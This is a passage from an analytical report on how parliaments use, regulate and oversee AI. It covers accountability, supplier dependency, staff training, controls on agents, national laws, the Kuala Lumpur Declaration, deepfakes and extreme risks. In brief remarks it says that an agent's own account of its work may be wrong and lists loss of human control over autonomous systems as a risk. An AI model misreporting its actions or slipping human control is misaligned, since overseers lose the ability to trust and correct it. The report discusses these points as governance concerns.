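None of these approaches settles who must answer for a mistake. Suppose an AI summary omits the main objection to a bill, a clerk approves the summary and members pass the bill. Chile's declaration would show that AI was used. Egge's approach would probably have required the clerk to review the summary carefully, and under POPVOX Foundation's approach the members would have cast their own votes. It would still be unclear whether the clerk, the manager who chose the tool, the supplier or the members who allowed its use should answer for the mistake.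 Rey notes that the IPU's 2026 report acknowledges that accountability "remains largely unaddressed".

Rey argues that elected members should have a larger part in deciding how parliaments use AI. In Rey's view, IT staff can decide on infrastructure and the administration can decide on tools for its own work, but members should help decide on AI for research, drafting or communication with voters, because these uses affect their political work. That seems right, although few voters will choose a candidate because of a parliament's AI policy. Members would probably need regular reports from named officials to hold anyone to account between elections.

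### Digital sovereignty

Two weeks before the Rome meeting, a provider switched off the AI model that one parliament was using. Officials at the meeting concluded that complete independence from suppliers was neither realistic nor desirable for most parliaments. They expected national AI models built in isolation to cost more and work less well, without giving parliaments real control. They preferred to manage dependency, which means knowing which suppliers and countries a parliament relies on, reducing that reliance where possible and planning for a loss of access.

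Such a plan includes being able to move work from one model to another. A parliament could keep its own test questions with correct answers, so that it can try out a new model within days. The officials also favoured a mixed approach, with commercial models for ordinary work and stricter requirements for sensitive data. The Spanish Senate runs AI on its own hardware, mainly for security. This keeps data in the building, but the Senate has to maintain the equipment itself.

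One session in Brussels, "The sovereignty paradox", covered how parliaments can regain control of their technology and data while agreeing on common rules. Another dealt with cloud services, which can make a parliament more efficient and resilient but raise questions about control of its data. According to Rey, one of the most debated topics at the conference was whether to host systems in the cloud, in-house or in a mixture of both.

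### AI literacy

Human review depends on reviewers who know how AI goes wrong. In April 2026, months before the Brussels session on AI literacy, the IPU held a webinar on the same subject. According to Digital Watch's *Building AI literacy in parliaments*, the topics included what AI can and cannot do, how to recognise bias and how to spot "hallucinations", the false statements that a model presents as fact. The IPU believes this training should reach people in every role.

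The officials in Rome found that staff learned better from colleagues and shared experience than from senior management's instructions. They also thought parliaments often overlooked middle managers, who have to promote AI while dealing with their teams' anxiety about it. There is little evidence on which kinds of training make people better at checking AI output. A parliament could test a course cheaply by giving staff AI summaries with deliberate mistakes before and after it, and counting how many they catch each time.

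### Controls before agents

Training will not be enough for agentic AI, because an agent can act before anyone has read its work. The UK Parliament built an agent to sort an MP's emails, forward requests for help to a caseworker and draft replies to campaign messages. Staff can correct a bad draft, but they cannot reliably recall an email forwarded to the wrong person. Davies reports that cost and complexity kept the agent from going live.

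The officials in Rome therefore wanted controls before parliaments deploy agents. They called for human checks during the work and for oversight independent of the agent, since an agent's own account of what it did may be wrong. They also wanted parliaments to isolate agents from other systems so that one error does not cause others.

They also thought parliaments should redesign their procedures first. Suppose a committee office keeps three lists of its members and only one is up to date. An experienced clerk knows which list to use, but an AI agent may send confidential papers to someone who left the committee last year.

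The officials also proposed that contracts for agents set goals, limits and security requirements. A parliament can specify in detail what a transcription system should do, but it cannot foresee every step an agent might take. The limits are much safer when the software enforces them. For example, an agent without permission to send email cannot do so by mistake, regardless of its instructions.

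## Parliaments as regulators and overseers of AI

Parliaments also help decide how everyone else may use AI. They can pass laws, question ministers, hold inquiries and control public spending. Questions and inquiries don't require a new law, so a parliament can start with them while it works out what an AI law should contain.

### Laws, questions, inquiries and budgets

South Korea's parliament passed a broad AI law, the Framework Act on AI, in December 2024. According to the IPU's *The role of parliaments in shaping our digital future*, the act sets transparency and safety standards for generative AI and for "high-impact" systems. Providers must disclose AI use in advance and label its output, or face administrative penalties. The act also offers the industry financial aid and supports clusters of AI firms. Regulating the industry and promoting it could conflict, because a government may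 be reluctant to penalize a company it has paid to attract.

Ireland's parliament has a committee that works only on AI. Most Irish committees follow a single government department, but this one oversees AI in all departments, according to the IPU's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026), an account of a May webinar. This helps when several departments have the same problem. If the welfare and education ministries both bought a faulty system from one supplier, for example, separate committees might each see an isolated mistake.

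The committee took evidence from youth, disability and justice organisations and published its first interim report in December 2025. One recommendation was to strengthen the regulators that will enforce AI rules. Ireland has made 15 existing regulators responsible for applying the EU's AI Act, with a new AI Office to coordinate them, and some of these regulators may know little about AI. It is unclear how many of the recommendations the government has accepted.

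Other parliaments have used more ordinary methods. The IPU's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), an online tracker, reports that members of Burkina Faso's transitional assembly asked the digital minister in March 2025 to explain the country's progress with AI. In Australia, the committee that audits public spending investigated AI in government and reported in February 2025 that departments were adopting AI inconsistently and were not open enough about decisions that involved algorithms. Members can discover such problems by asking departments what AI they use and why, without knowing how to build a model.

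Budgets give a parliament more direct power. It could, for instance, fund an AI system for assessing benefit claims only if the agency publishes the system's error rate.

The IPU's tracker covered 37 countries in June 2025, 57 that November and 68 in May 2026. Some of this growth probably comes from the IPU finding older activity, since it began compiling the data only in February 2025. The tracker also counts seminars and debates, so the number of countries that have passed an AI law is much smaller.

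### The 2024 resolution and the Kuala Lumpur Declaration

In October 2024, the IPU's member parliaments met in Geneva and unanimously adopted a resolution on how AI affects democracy, human rights and the rule of law. They called for rules that balance innovation with safeguards, for parliamentary oversight and for international cooperation, according to a concept note by the IPU (2025). They also wanted to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which can happen when, for example, a hiring system learns from past decisions that favoured men. The call for balance probably made unanimity easier, because parliaments that disagree about how strict the rules should be can all support it.

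The Kuala Lumpur conference in November 2025 turned the resolution into more specific advice. Delegates from 65 countries agreed on 13 recommendations in the IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025). The main ones were:

| Area | What parliaments should do |
|---|---|
| Existing law | Check whether laws on data protection, privacy, discrimination and cybersecurity need strengthening |
| Oversight | Give a parliamentary body the task of scrutinising AI, and hold the government to account for its AI strategy |
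| Political life | Bring parties together to agree rules on AI in campaigns, including fakes of politicians |
| Public debate | Hold national dialogues on ethical limits and support education about AI |
| Equality | Hold inquiries into gender bias and fairness in AI |
| Expertise | Train members and staff continuously, and find experts who can advise committees |
| Cooperation | Take part in international talks and help design a shared AI platform for parliaments |

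The recommendations do not bind any parliament, but the delegates asked parliaments to report their progress by 1 June 2026 and the organisers to publish a status report by 1 August. No status report appears to be public, so it is hard to tell how many parliaments have acted on the recommendations. In April 2026, an IPU committee meeting in Istanbul again urged parliaments to implement them. The committee acknowledged in its motion, *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026), that many parliaments struggle to keep up with the technology.

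A declaration like this can still have some influence if delegates bring it back to their own parliaments. Kenya's delegation did so in the Parliament of Kenya's *Report of the Proceedings of the Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), which it submitted to the Speaker with its own recommendations.

The delegates made their boldest demand in the introduction to the Declaration, where they urged governments and companies to agree quickly on "red lines", meaning things that AI must never do or be used for. The IPU featured this demand prominently in its press release, *Global legislators call for AI guardrails* (2025). But none of the Declaration's 13 recommendations mentions red lines, and the closest is the general advice to join international talks. The Declaration contains little guidance for members who want to pursue the idea at home.

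### AI and society at the Brussels conference

No account is available of what speakers said in Keynote 1, on AI and democracy. Anna Ascani's speech is the closest available record of Keynote 4, on making AI serve people, but she may have given it in another session.

Parliaments can act directly on Ascani's call for stronger universities and public research, because in most countries they approve the funding. This funding would probably do more to spread knowledge than to spread computing power, since a well-funded university might still have to rent its computers from the few companies Ascani warned about.

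To turn Ascani's principle of human responsibility into law, a parliament would have to define which decisions affect someone's rights and what the responsible person must do. If software recommended stopping a family's benefits and the law required only an official's signature, the official could sign without properly checking the recommendation, as can happen when human review inside parliaments is hurried.

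According to Aise, Ascani argued that protecting young people was only half the task and that the other half belonged to schools, which should make investment in teachers the priority. Ascani also called for training and social protection for workers whose tasks disappear.

The Kuala Lumpur Declaration mentions neither children nor workers, though *Global legislators call for AI guardrails* (2025), a press release from the CPA, one of the co-organisers, includes a warning about "massive worker displacement". Some parliaments had already passed laws to protect children. Chile's September 2025 law, for example, requires online platforms to verify users' ages and offer parental controls, and restricts targeted advertising.

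On 12 November, five days before the conference opened, its host, the European Parliament, passed a resolution on AI by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Like Ascani, its members insisted on human responsibility, in their case for political decisions. They also proposed adding rights to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, covering a person's identity and likeness and the transparency of algorithms. The resolution cannot create these rights by itself, because the member states would have to agree to change the Charter.

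The members also called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can look for uranium and the large plants that enrich it, but anyone who obtains a copy of an AI model can duplicate it cheaply. An agreement might work better if it covered the specialised chips and data centres that developers need to train the largest models. It is unclear whether delegates discussed the resolution at the conference.

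No text of the conference's outcome document is available, so it is impossible to know whether delegates adopted it as planned, what it contains on AI, or how it differs from the Kuala Lumpur Declaration.

### Deepfakes, disinformation and digital violence

Deepfakes can deceive voters, for example when a fake recording of a candidate appears the night before an election, too late to be corrected. They can also damage trust even if few people believe them, because once people know that such fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. According to a report by the Parliament of Kenya, speakers in Kuala Lumpur mentioned AI-generated content in recent campaigns in Ireland, the Netherlands and the United States. The report gives no evidence that this content changed an election result.

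For the Brussels session on disinformation, the organisers suggested digital literacy, greater openness and more public participation. Openness could help with fakes of parliamentary business. If a parliament publishes complete video of every sitting, anyone can check a suspicious clip against it. This does not work for a fake phone call, because there is no official recording.

Openness, such as a "made with AI" label, also does little against the intimate images covered in the session on digital violence, because a sexual deepfake can humiliate its target even when everybody knows it is fake. Such abuse may discourage women from standing for election. The IPU committee in Istanbul wanted parliaments to treat gender-based violence that uses technology as a core issue in AI governance.

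Parliaments have tried several kinds of law against deepfakes:

| Place | Approach |
|---|---|
| EU | Requires labels on AI-generated content and the removal of illegal material |
| Singapore, 2024 | Addresses deepfakes during elections |
| Chile, April 2025 | Raises penalties by up to half for psychological violence against women that involves technologies such as AI |
| Colombia, July 2025 | Raises penalties for identity fraud that uses AI, especially deepfakes |
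| Cyprus, March 2026 | Prohibits sharing AI imitations of a person without explicit consent |

Heavier penalties only matter if the police can find the culprit, who may be anonymous or abroad. A bill introduced in Belgium in May 2026 would also let victims quickly request the removal or blocking of a deepfake. In Austria, a parliamentary committee discussed making it a crime to create a harmful deepfake as well as to share one. Prosecutors could then act before the image spreads, but they would often not know about it until someone shared it.

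Cyprus's consent rule is easier to apply, because a victim does not have to prove that anyone was deceived. But a rule this broad could cover political satire unless it includes an exception for it, since few politicians would consent to a video that mocks them. The IPU's tracker describes these laws but has no figures on whether they have reduced abuse, and most of the laws are too recent to evaluate fairly.

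### Extreme risks

In 2026 the IPU also published an issue brief, *Democratic control of artificial intelligence*, on the role of parliaments in addressing extreme risks. The IPU describes it as a set of practical steps towards democratic accountability, international cooperation and public safety. The announcement of a related webinar, the IPU's *Extreme risks from AI*, lists four main concerns from independent experts. Very little on the Brussels programme matched them:

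| Extreme risk | Closest subject on the Brussels programme |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled cyberattacks, including risks to nuclear command and control | Parliaments' own cybersecurity |
| Help for non-experts in making biological or chemical weapons | None |
| Manipulation on a scale that could undermine democracy | Disinformation |
| Loss of human control over highly autonomous systems | Agentic AI, but only as a tool for legislative work |

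The IPU's web page on AI lists "potential extinction-level events" among the dangers, but nothing in the conference programme reflects this concern. Delegates may have raised such risks in the open discussion after Keynote 1.

This is probably because the conference series is about technology inside parliaments, while the IPU runs a separate series of webinars on AI policy. The speakers it listed for its webinar on extreme risks included Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, and Lori Trahan, a US congresswoman who co-sponsored a bill to strengthen oversight of advanced AI. The division makes sense for planning events, but it meant Brussels delegates could attend four sessions on AI without hearing about its most serious risks.

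These risks concern parliaments. The webinar announcement refers to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that calls on governments to agree on binding international prohibitions. In many countries, parliament must approve a treaty before the government can ratify it. The IPU also argues that elected representatives should help decide how much risk is acceptable, because this is a judgement about what a society will tolerate.

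### Expertise and speed

A common objection is that parliaments are too slow and know too little to oversee AI. Delegates in Kuala Lumpur called this the "pacing problem". The Kenyan report describes how members struggle to understand new technology, how governments and companies often have more technical staff than parliaments, and how parliaments lag behind in using the technology themselves.

AI models changed a great deal as Brazil's main AI bill moved through parliament. The bill dates from 2023, the Senate passed it in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies set up a special committee on AI only in May 2025. Legislating too quickly is also risky, because a law written for current chatbots may not suit later AI agents. At the IPU's May webinar, Ali A. Ahmed of Kenya's parliament asked how legislators could avoid acting too early without waiting too long.

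Participants suggested starting with existing laws, which is quick but leaves gaps. Khusela Sangoni, who chairs the South African committee responsible for digital technology, reported that the country's data protection and cybercrime laws were not designed for biased algorithms or automated decisions. Participants also favoured more flexible laws. A parliament could write the main principles into an act and let a regulator update the technical details. The rules would change faster, but unelected officials would make more of the important choices, so parliament would need to watch the regulator closely.

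Parliaments can also build up their own knowledge. The Irish committee's early conclusion was that a permanent committee might work best, since its members would not have to relearn the subject for each inquiry. The committee also consults a council of academics. Advice from people without a stake in the outcome is important. The campaign group ControlAI reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that several lawmakers and aides said technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that they were glad of a chance to ask "silly questions". ControlAI also has a cause to promote, so a parliament that heard only from companies and campaigners would still lack neutral advice.

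In its resolution, the European Parliament proposed an "AI observatory" to help committees study AI and check how AI laws work in practice. Members want it to be budget-neutral, which presumably means moving existing staff or money from other work. A large institution may manage this, but a small parliament may have no staff to spare. The shared platform that delegates proposed in Kuala Lumpur would help small parliaments more, if it gets funding.

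Public consultation can make up for some missing expertise. South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy in early 2026 and withdrew it after receiving public comments, some of them noting that AI had written parts of the text. The episode also suggests that governments are not always far ahead of parliaments in AI expertise.

At a July 2026 meeting in Geneva that the IPU (2026) helped to organise, panellists argued that democratic institutions should not leave AI governance to technical experts. This argument works well for some questions, such as whether an employer may let software dismiss people, which members of parliament are as well placed as engineers to decide. They cannot judge for themselves whether a new model could help someone make a weapon, but they can require developers to let qualified people test it, and then decide what level of risk the law should permit.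 Parliaments' lack of technical expertise is therefore a stronger argument against their writing technical standards than against their overseeing AI.

Parliaments also face a problem of jurisdiction, which more expertise would not solve. Delegates in Kuala Lumpur noted that an AI service may rely on data, a model and computers in several countries. A small country's parliament can question its own ministers about such a service, but it may be unable to compel the company that built the model to appear before a committee.
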